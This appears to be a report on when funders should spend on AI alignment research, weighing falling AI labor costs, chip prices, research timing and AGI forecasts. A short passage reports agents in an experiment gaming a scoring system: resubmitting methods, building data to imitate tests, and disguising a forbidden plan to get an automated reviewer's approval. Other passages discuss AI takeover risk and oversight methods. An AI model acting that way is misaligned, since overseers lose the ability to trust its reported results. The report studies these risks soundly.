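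Newer models have surpassed the one used in both experiments, but they still haven't closed the gap. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Publications* tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results complicate the case for waiting until AI makes research cheaper. If agents can already work on well-understood alignment failures for a few dollars an hour, a funder gains little by saving money for that work. Waiting makes more sense for research that AI can't yet do but probably will be able to do before the deadline.

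### When part of the work stays expensive

Suppose 80% of a research project's cost goes to work that becomes a hundred times cheaper, such as writing code and running experiments. The other 20% goes to work that costs the same as before, such as choosing the question and judging the results. A project that costs $100 today will then cost 80 cents for the first part and $20 for the second, or $20.80 in all, which is only 4.8 times cheaper. In the three-year example, the waiting ratio drops from 1.21 to 0.58, so the funder should spend now.

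How cheap the automated part becomes hardly matters. Even if it were free, the project would still cost $20, and the ratio would be 0.60. The size of the remaining part matters far more, as the table shows for a hundredfold fall in the cost of everything else.

| Share of today's cost that stays the same | Later cost of a $100 project | Times cheaper | Waiting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 100 | 12.1 |
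| 5% | $5.95 | 16.8 | 2.03 |
| 10% | $10.90 | 9.2 | 1.11 |
| 20% | $20.80 | 4.8 | 0.58 |
| 50% | $50.50 | 2.0 | 0.24 |

The break-even point is about 11%. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a funder should wait only if AI can take over roughly nine-tenths of the work, measured by what it costs today.

The calculation assumes that projects keep the same mix of work. A funder could do better by changing that mix, for example by running many more experiments to make up for less careful planning. The agents in Chen's experiment did something like this when they tried about 150 methods. The funder could also do worse if cheap AI labor makes good human researchers scarcer. If their pay doubles, the $20 becomes $40, the project is only 2.5 times cheaper and the ratio falls to 0.30.

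The makeup of the remaining 20% also matters, because some of it may be chips for experiments rather than people. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. If all of the 20% were computing and got cheaper at that rate, the project would become 13 times cheaper in three years and the ratio would be 1.58. But this requires chips to keep getting cheaper, which is least certain when funders most want them.

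For alignment research, a large share of the remaining work is likely to be checking. If a person needs one hour to check each ten hours of AI work, then at the wages in Chen's experiment, checking adds $15 to each $4 hour of AI labor. Making the AI labor free would reduce the $19 total by only about a fifth.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra noted that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve using AI more and more in safety work. She thinks the crucial step is working out how to rely on what the AI produces. Checking everything slows the work down, but with less checking, people may hand AI systems enough power to take over. So a funder who skips checks to save money adds to that risk.

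Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone may produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. On this view, cheap research could be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to go ahead when they should have stopped.

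Chen's experiment, in which agents worked under a strict scoring system, offers a mild example. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they submitted, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. Most were resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In some cases an agent built training data to imitate the tests or disguised a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of these became a reported result, but the team warns that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. People checking work on a research question without a score would have much less evidence to rely on.

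### Why prices could rise in crunch time

The price series all cover ordinary market conditions, but funders who save for AI labor mostly expect to spend in crunch time. Cotra's plan for that period is to redirect AI labor from making AI more capable to making it safe. She warned that developers may then want the chips needed for this work for their next models.

If AI systems are speeding up AI development, chips used for that work become very valuable, and developers will pay more for chips or keep more of their own. A foundation that wants to rent chips or buy time on a model has to pay as much as the computing is worth to developers.

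The supply of chips probably can't catch up with demand quickly. Cotra points out that people talk much more about AI automating the software side of AI research than about AI automating chip factories, because the factories will be automated later. Until then, demand for computing could grow very fast while the number of chips still depends on ordinary factories. She thinks very capable AI systems may take a year or two to get robots to run those factories and produce more of what they need.

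Demand was already outrunning supply in 2026, according to a guide to AI chips on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. The guide dates from May, and Epoch kept that description when it updated the guide in November. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explained that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work.

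A funder would also be bidding against companies with very large budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that its spending on computing is quadrupling every year. If that continues for one more year, Anthropic alone will be spending about $160 billion a year, which is more than one generous estimate of all the money AI safety donors will have.

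Higher chip prices need not make research more expensive, because each chip may do more of it. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An intelligence explosion would speed up such gains. If renting a chip became five times more expensive and better software let it do twenty times as much research, an hour of research would cost a quarter of what it did before. In the three-year example, though, a fourfold fall in price gives a ratio of only 0.48. Prices would have to fall much further before waiting until crunch time became the better choice, and developers would also have to let the funder use their best models.

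### Buying AI labor on a large scale

In 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety and philanthropy, proposed that funders think seriously about buying AI labor. He worried that donors may soon have far more money, almost $100 billion by his estimate, than existing organizations can use well. He thinks the remaining good opportunities are already several times worse than the average grant, because funders have taken the best ones, and that doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar.

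Stein-Perlman could think of only two uses of money that might still do good at an almost unlimited scale. One is to pay to run trained AI models (inference) that do safety work during an intelligence explosion. The other is to buy control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survive and money can still buy such things. He thinks buying galaxies is a worse use of money than AI safety grants are today, so AI labor is the more serious option.

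He calls the idea very uncertain, and says that even if AI labor turns out to matter a great deal, funders may not be able to spend $10 billion or more on it effectively. Although he sees a use for saved money, he thinks funders should spend more now. He expects much more money to enter the field, and thinks a dollar spent before it arrives will do more than one spent later or never spent.

The experiments partly support his doubts. At $4 an hour, $10 billion would buy 2.5 billion hours of AI work, enough to run about 285,000 agents nonstop for a year. The agents in Chen's experiment needed people to define a failure and find reliable tests for it before they could start. Those in Kirgis's experiment each left more than half of their $3,000 in AI credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it and their papers weren't good enough. A bigger budget alone wouldn't have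 improved either team's research. To spend billions, a funder would need many more good questions, and ways of checking the answers, than the field has now.

Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is more hopeful. In it, Forethought researchers MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss early work on the idea that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. An organization that wants to grow today has to find, hire and train people. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that limit, because a funder could start a thousand copies as easily as one. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of unusual bargains for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

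They think a donor who takes AI seriously could plausibly multiply her money 10- to 100-fold by investing it in the meantime. If 20% of the work stays expensive, a tenfold return instead of the example's 73% growth would raise the ratio from 0.58 to about 3.4. But a boom big enough to produce such returns would probably also raise the price of AI labor, so the funder would keep only part of the gain.

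MacAskill worries, against his own argument, that spending a lot of money well may require people to try things in the real world, see what happens and try again, which no amount of AI labor can speed up. Something similar could happen in alignment research. The training runs in Chen's experiment took half an hour, so an agent could fit up to 96 of them, one after another, into 48 hours. But Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. If each experiment takes three days, a researcher can run only ten in a month that build on each other's results. A funder with billions of dollars could run thousands of experiments side by side, but she would still have to wait three days for the results of one before using them to design the next.

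## Why early groundwork can be worth more than later work

If each experiment has to build on the one before, the only way to fit in more of them is to start sooner. This is one reason an hour of alignment research this year could be worth more than an hour three years from now. The ratio in the three-year example, one early hour worth five late ones, was invented. The real ratio varies by kind of work, and for some kinds a late hour is probably worth more.

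### Ord's five effects

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) describes five ways in which timing changes the value of work against existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. One favors working later, and the other four favor working earlier.

The effect in favor of later work is nearsightedness. People see a distant problem less clearly than a close one, so they are more likely to work on the wrong part of it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had chosen an unimportant part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulating AI research mattered more. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she would have achieved more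 by waiting until she knew more.

Ord guesses that early research on a specific risk may be worth less than a tenth as much as later research, mainly because of nearsightedness but also because people will build better tools in the meantime. The waiting ratio already counts better tools in the falling price of research, so a funder who put Ord's estimate into the ratio unchanged would count them twice.

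Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and turning it around. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists for one danger when it should be training people who could work on several. A correction improves everything that comes after it, so it is worth more the earlier it comes. In alignment research, someone might show that a popular way of making models honest only teaches them to hide their lies. If half the field relies on that method, showing this in 2026 instead of 2029 saves those researchers three years of misdirected work.

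Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or an organization more capable for a long time and takes little effort to maintain. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord also counts better time management, political influence and, for an organization, a lower risk of collapse. The value of self-improvement depends heavily on how much time is left. A three-month course that makes a researcher 20% more productive makes up for the lost time after 15 months of work, so it is worth taking five years before the deadline but not one year before.

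Growth means using work now to bring in more work later, mostly by recruiting. Ord thought a movement could grow by 10% or more a year until it had reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and would then level off. He warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He also estimated that an early hour of recruiting could bring in a hundred later hours, but that would take time. If the gain came only from compound growth at 20% a year, it would take about 25 years, and after three years the original hour would have become only 1.7 hours.

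Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was less certain about the effect of serial depth than about the others. This effect clearly rules out leaving all the research to the last year, but the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. He wasn't sure how that compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

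Ord concluded that people should concentrate first on setting the course, improving their abilities and growing, and do more of the research on specific risks later. He expected career advice to shift over the decades from recruiting and course setting, to building up flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to specialist technical work. He thought some early research was still useful for later work, because it can show whether a danger is real, win enough academic respect to attract many more researchers, or keep a movement from becoming so abstract that nobody will fund it.

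Ord assumed that people had 25 to 35 years to prepare for advanced AI. Someone who expects it within five years is near the end of Ord's schedule, when he recommends technical work. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now than in 2014, because researchers can run experiments on AI systems that may well resemble the ones they worry about.

### Groundwork for AI researchers

Ord was thinking about human labor. If AI systems do most of the later research, early work can also make each hour of their labor more productive.

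The best evidence for this is an experiment in which Chen's agents could not start work on a failure until people had found reliable tests for it, while human ideas about methods gave the agents no advantage. This is only one experiment, on failures that researchers already understood well, but it suggests that people preparing for cheap AI labor should spend their time turning vague worries into failures that a computer can detect.

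Defining the problem matters even when no automatic test is possible. Kirgis's agents, for example, had no score to guide them. If the researchers had written down in advance which results would count as an answer and which shortcuts would not, the agents might have been less likely to accept a small artificial dataset as enough, though nobody has tested this.

A record of failed experiments could also help. Researchers rarely publish these, so an agent that learns from published papers will probably repeat some of them. The record would save the most time where a single experiment takes days.

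People need preparation too, since their skill will matter more if AI multiplies what they can do. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests two ways to prepare for when AI systems can work on a problem but people struggle to judge the results. A researcher can work on the problem herself, so she can later supervise AI systems as a professor supervises graduate students. Or she can work on general methods of oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate each other, which would let people use more powerful systems at the same level of risk.

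Even a capable AI system takes time to put to use. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* recommends building the systems for automated safety research early, and quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He thought that, quite optimistically, there might be one year with AI that speeds up work threefold and another with AI that speeds it up tenfold. Those two years would yield 13 years' worth of work, or 11 more than usual. He expected that the field might lose half of this gain to delays in adopting the AI, safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, which would leave about six extra years. If preparation cut that loss from a half to a quarter, the field would gain almost three more years' worth of research.

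The same reasoning works for money. Suppose a funder has $10 million and her investments grow by 20% a year. Over three years, 20% of a project's cost stays the same and the rest becomes a hundred times cheaper, so a project that costs $1 million today will cost $208,000. If she saves everything, she will have $17.3 million, enough for 83 projects.

Now suppose she spends $2 million this year on definitions and tests, and this halves the part of the work that AI can't do, from 20% to 10%. The remaining $8 million grows to $13.8 million, and a project costs only $109,000, so she can pay for 127 projects. Saving all the money would be better only if the groundwork cost more than $4.8 million.

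No one knows whether $2 million of groundwork would have that effect. Unlike savings, though, the groundwork produces tests that other people can use, so their AI labor would benefit even if she never managed to spend the rest of her money.

### The case against early research

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard way of training chatbots with human feedback, was much more skeptical of early work. In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, he wrote that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe.

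Christiano made this judgment in passing, while discussing whether faster AI progress is always bad. He mentioned research as one reason why a year near the end is worth more than a year now, but he offered no calculation. He also said that the gap between early and late research was smaller on average than for most of the work, which makes sense if a few early projects did much of the good. Suppose nine out of ten early projects are each worth a tenth of a late one, and the tenth is worth five late ones. The average early project is then worth 0.59 of a late one, although nearly all of them look like a waste of time. A funder who could pick out the exceptional project would pay for it now and postpone the other nine.

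Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would conclude in hindsight that really good safety work began only once researchers had AI systems in which they could study the risks. Researchers now have such systems. Chen's experiment used ten failures that people could measure in existing models, which was hardly possible when Ord was writing. So a tenfold penalty is more plausible for work from 2014 than for work done today, unless the next few years bring another change as large.

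Research can also lose its value over time, even if it was right when it was done. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend, and the model includes a rate at which research loses value. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if advanced AI did not arrive until 2050.

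Over 28 years, this means research loses between 4% and 15% of its remaining value each year, which leaves between 19% and 65% of the original value after ten years. Cook and Corlouer divide by 38 years instead of 28, which gives losses of about 3% to 12% a year and leaves between 30% and 73% after ten years. Cook, who chose the numbers, says he thought about each of them for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer, so the range deserves more attention than either end of it.

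At the corrected rates, research done today would keep between 61% and 88% of its value over a three-year wait. If the assumption that an early hour is worth five late ones doesn't already account for this loss, the waiting ratio in the three-year example rises from 1.21 to between 1.38 and 1.98. Research going stale therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but the loss is far less than tenfold.

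Assuming that research loses value at a steady yearly rate is a simplification. A finding about how one model responds to a certain trick may be out of date when the next model comes out, while a mathematical proof stays true. Work that no longer applies may still have been worth doing if it drew people into the field or made the next piece of research easier. Cook and Corlouer couldn't decide whether existing research makes new research easier or harder overall, so they set the effect to zero. Existing research can divide a problem into pieces that newcomers can work on with less background, but it also gives them more to read before they start, and a field may end up waiting for a few people to solve a few hard problems.

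### One researcher's audit

In *You should delay engineering heavy research*, written around the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher went back over five papers from the previous year and asked whether each would have been better done later. Three had come at the right time:

- One showed how to steal part of a commercial language model, and people need to know about a security hole as soon as possible.
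- A survey of open problems in alignment became a reference for other researchers.
- The third showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request, and other teams soon built on that.

The other two had come too early. For one, the team ran a competition in which some people attacked language models and others defended them. The team spent most of its effort building the platform, and the models were soon out of date. The researcher thought a team could do the same study in 2026 with much less work and more relevant results. The other was a 56-page paper on checking whether AI forecasters contradict themselves, written when good AI forecasters barely existed. A quick 15-page version might have been enough.

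Machine learning conferences and journals had accepted all five papers or were likely to, so the bad timing didn't show in the usual signs of quality. The researcher also acknowledged becoming better at research by doing the work, including the work that came too early. This is Ord's self-improvement effect, and a funder who looks only at the papers will miss it.

The audit led to a rule of thumb, which assumes that coding time halves every year. Under this rule, anyone planning a large project first writes down why it has to happen this year instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. The researcher compares this to space travel, where a probe launched toward another star in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because its engines would be much better.

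### What people can't leave to later AI

Some work has to happen early even if later AI systems could do it better. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look at problems that very fast technological progress could bring, from new weapons to the rights of digital beings, and ask which of them people can leave to AI. They see two reasons why a problem can't wait. It may arrive before there is an aligned AI system able to solve it, or its solution may work only if people begin before the intelligence explosion. The second reason applies to agreements to share power after the explosion and to reforms of slow institutions.

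Institutions pose this problem because AI speeds up some things much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of technological change happening at the same pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar if AI speeds up research tenfold while elections, negotiations and human learning take as long as ever.

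People have to be able to trust the first AI systems that do large amounts of alignment research, and they can't leave it to those systems to work out how they should be checked. If Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are right that AI could produce convincing research with errors nobody notices, this is the most urgent part of the work. Research on how to align far more capable systems can mostly wait until AI can help, provided that the checking works.

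Agreements with AI developers also need to be made early. A foundation that wants to use a developer's best models in crunch time needs a contract that specifies how much computing power it will get and when. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not have one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives another example, a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take so long to build that a funder couldn't make up for a late start by spending more at the end.

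### Which work to do early

A funder can calculate the waiting ratio separately for each kind of work to help sort them. Using the growth rate and the two chances from the three-year example, she should wait if the work will become ten times cheaper, unless an early hour is worth more than about six late ones. If the work won't become cheaper, she should pay for it now unless a late hour is worth more than about 1.65 early ones.

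The table applies this to four kinds of work. The numbers in the middle columns are invented, but they follow from the arguments above.

| Kind of work | Times cheaper in three years | Late hours worth as much as one early hour | Waiting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people to direct and check AI research | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Turning a vague worry into a measurable failure | 2 | 5 | 0.24 |
| An experiment that changes what other researchers do | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
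| A large engineering project on models that will soon be out of date | 10 | 0.5 | 12.1 |

The ratios differ 60-fold, so a single ratio for all alignment research would be misleading. A funder who calculated an average of 1.21 and saved her whole budget would neglect work worth five times as much now as later.

AI may soon take over part of the groundwork too. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates areas of safety research by how easily AI could do them. Evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) are among the easier ones because they have clear goals and quick feedback. Threat modeling (working out how an AI system might cause harm) is harder, as is the kind of research into a model's inner workings that depends on insight. So people can probably leave much of the writing of test questions to AI, but they should decide now what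 the tests should measure. Otherwise agents would be writing the tests used to judge their own work, and some of Chen's agents tried to cheat even on tests that people had chosen.

The case for postponing research is stronger when nobody could use the results soon. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives the example of studying a specific long-term scenario when the results can't be applied soon enough. It is harder to foresee what will be useful that far ahead, the work has more time to become outdated, and it doesn't guide other researchers in the meantime.

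A researcher can plan a large engineering project now and have AI carry it out later. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an older set of interviews, researchers described forming hypotheses and planning as vital, but their accounts suggested that this work takes up relatively little of a project's time. If planning takes a tenth of the time, a funder can pay for ten plans today for the price of one finished project, and decide in two years which ones AI agents should carry out.

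## Not knowing when advanced AI will arrive

A funder who pays for ten plans now and has AI agents carry out the best ones in two years is counting on advanced AI not arriving before then. She can't be sure it won't, but she can estimate the probability that it arrives in each year. If she puts it at 5% for 2027, 10% for 2028 and 15% for 2029, there is a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by the start of 2030. That 70% is the fourth factor in the waiting ratio, because money she still holds after advanced AI arrives can't pay for preparation.

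Current forecasts run from 2027 to the middle of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave 2050 as the date for AI that outdoes a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person.

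Definitions explain part of the gap, since a company may be able to do without human researchers long before AI can do most office work. But the choice of forecaster still matters a lot. In the three-year example, a funder should save only if the chance of still having time is above 58%. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, put a 10% chance on AI that could take over the world arriving within three years. That leaves a 90% chance of still having time and raises the ratio from 1.21 to 1.56. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's coauthors, then put a 28% chance on AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work arriving before the current US presidential term ends. His figure gives a ratio of 1.24. If the funder instead takes the November forecast at face value and treats that milestone as her deadline, she has less than an even chance of still having time, and the ratio is below 0.86.

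### Cheaper research and less time

The price of alignment research and the time left to do it are linked. AI that makes an hour of this research cheaper also makes it cheaper to build the next, more capable AI system, which shortens the time left. So research is likely to be cheapest in the futures where saved money is most likely to come too late.

Suppose that AI progress over the next three years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that research can no longer help once advanced AI arrives. The last column of the table shows how much research a saved dollar buys before then, compared with a dollar spent now, counting only the fall in the price of research and the chance that advanced AI has not yet arrived.

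| AI progress | Times cheaper | Chance there is still time | Research bought in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Slow | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Average | 16 | 52.5% | 2.45 |

Multiplying the average price factor by the average chance gives 16 × 0.525 = 8.4, which is more than three times too high because it uses a roughly even chance of getting the 30-fold bargain. In the fast case, the funder's chance of getting it is one in ten.

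The other three factors in the three-year example multiply to about 0.17. Using 8.4, the product of the averages, gives a waiting ratio of 1.45, so she saves. Using 2.45 gives 0.42, so she spends. Multiplying the averages leads her to save even though spending is better whether progress is fast, with a waiting ratio of 0.52, or slow, with a ratio of 0.33.

She might hope that AI shares will make up the difference, because they would probably rise sharply in the fast case. If her money grows tenfold in that case and not at all in the slow one, the ratio rises to about 1.6. But 94% of that value comes from futures in which progress is fast and there is still time, which have a total probability of only 5%. Hardly anyone could claim to know whether the chance of still having time in the fast case is 10% or 5%, and at 5% the ratio drops to 0.85.

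For some research, falling prices are less closely tied to the arrival of advanced AI. Work that today's models can already do also gets cheaper because developers compete on price and small models catch up with older large ones, and neither trend necessarily brings advanced AI much closer. For the hardest alignment research, the two are closely tied almost by definition. A funder who waits until AI can do that research cheaply is waiting for advanced AI itself, or for something that may come only shortly before it.

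### Acting as if it comes soon

Some people accept that the date is uncertain but still plan only for early dates. If advanced AI arrives in 2040, people will have fourteen more years to work on alignment, and they can later do much of what nobody does today. If it arrives in 2028, only the work of the next year or so will count. On this view, people working now should prepare for early arrival and leave the late cases to people working later.

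Forethought's research note on short timelines gives two more reasons to focus on early dates. Fewer people prepare for them, and the risk that AI systems take over is higher if advanced AI comes early. But the note concludes that effort aimed at early dates does not obviously do the most good. The value of focusing on a date depends on its probability multiplied by what Forethought calls leverage, meaning what effort can achieve if that date is the true one.

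Whether to work on the near term or a later period can depend on how likely AI is to arrive in each. On Ord's figures, there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and about a 40% chance that it arrives between then and 2038. Someone who agrees with him should work only on the next three years if an hour aimed at them does more than four times as much good as an hour aimed at the later period, assuming in each case that AI arrives in the period the work was aimed at. On Kokotajlo's March figures, the chance is 28% for the current presidential term and 35% for the next, so an hour aimed at the current term needs to do only 1.25 times as much good.

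To compare leverage, Forethought considered three cases, in which AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It also considered how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover, a question that people who argue for early dates tend to leave out. Two researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, of having people with good enough values in charge, and of those people not going wrong later. They put the value of the future 29% and 54% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and both rated 2035 well above 2045. Their main worries were that a small group would seize power if AI comes early, and that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence if it comes late.

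Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if advanced AI arrives in 2035 should focus on a 2027 arrival only if she could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks that researchers and policy experts who know the field and can start at once probably meet this condition, but doubts that funders do. If advanced AI is a year away, people are scarcer than money, and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars while still training the staff. With more time, the field can grow. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Slower progress would probably also mean a longer crunch time in which to buy AI labor. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on cases closer to 2035.

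The estimates behind this advice are uncertain. The researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to estimate that the future is most valuable if advanced AI arrives early. The advice to funders rests mostly on how hard it is to spend money quickly, and that point holds even if the future is equally valuable whenever advanced AI arrives.

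If advanced AI arrives late, later people can provide the money and do much of the research, but Forethought points out that some of the preparation has to start early. It gives the example of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach an influential one. Some work aimed at an early arrival also keeps its value if AI arrives late, since a research community that forms around an urgent problem can move on to others.

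### Ord's case for a spread of work

Ord thinks everyone should hold broad timelines, meaning probabilities spread over many years, rather than argue over whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and nobody can judge all their evidence. To be confident of a narrow range of years, a person would have to believe that most of these people are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

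Individual forecasters give wide ranges, though people remember only one year from each. In the distribution Ord examined, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI at the level of top experts would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord suggests that a policymaker who heard all this would conclude that it could happen next year or six presidential terms from now. Someone who plans only for 2030 will be unprepared if it arrives in 2027 and will neglect work that takes ten years to produce results.

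Ord uses a book to show how much the possibility of early transformative AI reduces the value of a slow project. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. He once thought there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. The same calculation applies to training students or founding a research field. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it.

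He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next one. How far this applies depends on her probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. A five-year project that keeps 80% of its value needs to be only 1.25 times as good as one that produces results immediately. Under Kokotajlo's March distribution, a five-year project keeps less than half its value and has to be more than twice as good. For anyone who accepts the November forecasts, very few five-year projects would be worth starting now.

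The world will also look different if advanced AI comes late. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and by 2035 other companies may lead the field with other methods. Ord is therefore less enthusiastic about work that depends on the details of today's world. In alignment research, this is a reason to favor tests and methods that would carry over to a different kind of system over studies of how one current model behaves.

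Ord wants people to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. In a simple model, each doubling of the effort on a case adds the same amount of value. The best share of effort for each case is then proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good an hour of work does in that case. If early arrival has a 25% chance and twice the leverage of late arrival, the early case has a weight of 0.5 and the late case 0.75. The field should then put 40% of its effort into the early case, rather than 25%.

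He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it's hard to see what the whole field is doing. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at early arrival is more neglected and more concrete, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather each person specialize in one time horizon while the field as a whole covers many. A large funder can spread its own budget across horizons, but a single researcher has to look at what others are doing.

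### Waiting to find out

If so much depends on when advanced AI arrives, a funder might prefer to hold her money until the date is clearer. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in fifteen, and she can pay for quick experiments or for training new researchers. A dollar spent on experiments is worth 3 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. A dollar spent on training is worth nothing if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. If she chooses today, either option is worth 2 per dollar on average.

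Suppose she waits a year and learns for certain which case she is in. If AI is coming early, a third of the time has gone, and the experiments are worth only 1.5. If it is coming late, the training is still worth 3.6. The average is 2.55, so waiting is better than choosing at once. But if the year gives her only a hint that is right 60% of the time, the best average she can get by waiting is 1.8, and she should choose at once. The hint has to be right about 74% of the time before waiting is the better choice.

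Recent experience suggests that forecasts can change a lot in a year. Hassabis said in December 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away. By May he was saying around 2030, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the date for AI that can do a company's programming well over a year earlier in just three months. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, had raised his chance of human-level AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Earlier that month, Lifland and colleagues had shortened their forecasts after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

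*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. A funder who waited through those months would have learned mostly that she had less time than she thought. If she expects to shorten her forecast again next year, she has no reason to wait until then to do it.

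The evidence is mixed, though. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on test tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter tasks in real research work than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the fast forecasts. Even after a year of unusually rich evidence, well-informed people still disagree about whether AI is one year or many years from replacing researchers.

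Ord expects this uncertainty to last until events settle it, by which time only crude, hurried responses will be possible. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a warning period before advanced AI arrives, but a warning helps a funder only if she can turn money into research quickly. Carol N (2026), writing for the funding platform Manifund, argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that early grants let funders see what worked and try again, a process that takes calendar time. She doubts that a funder used to giving small amounts can give away huge amounts well at short notice.

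### Whether arrival is the deadline

So far, this report has treated the arrival of advanced AI as the end of a funder's chance to help. MacAskill and Davidson, who think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, reject this assumption in Forethought's podcast episode. They think funders should worry instead about the later date when people can no longer affect the outcome.

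There may still be time then either because advanced AI has not arrived or because it has arrived but people can still direct what happens. In the fast case of the earlier table, the chance that it has not arrived is 10%. If there is a 30% chance that people still have influence after it arrives, the total chance that there is still time is 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%. In the slow case, the same 30% raises the waiting ratio from 0.42 to 1.13, so the funder should save. She breaks even if the chance of influence is about 25%.

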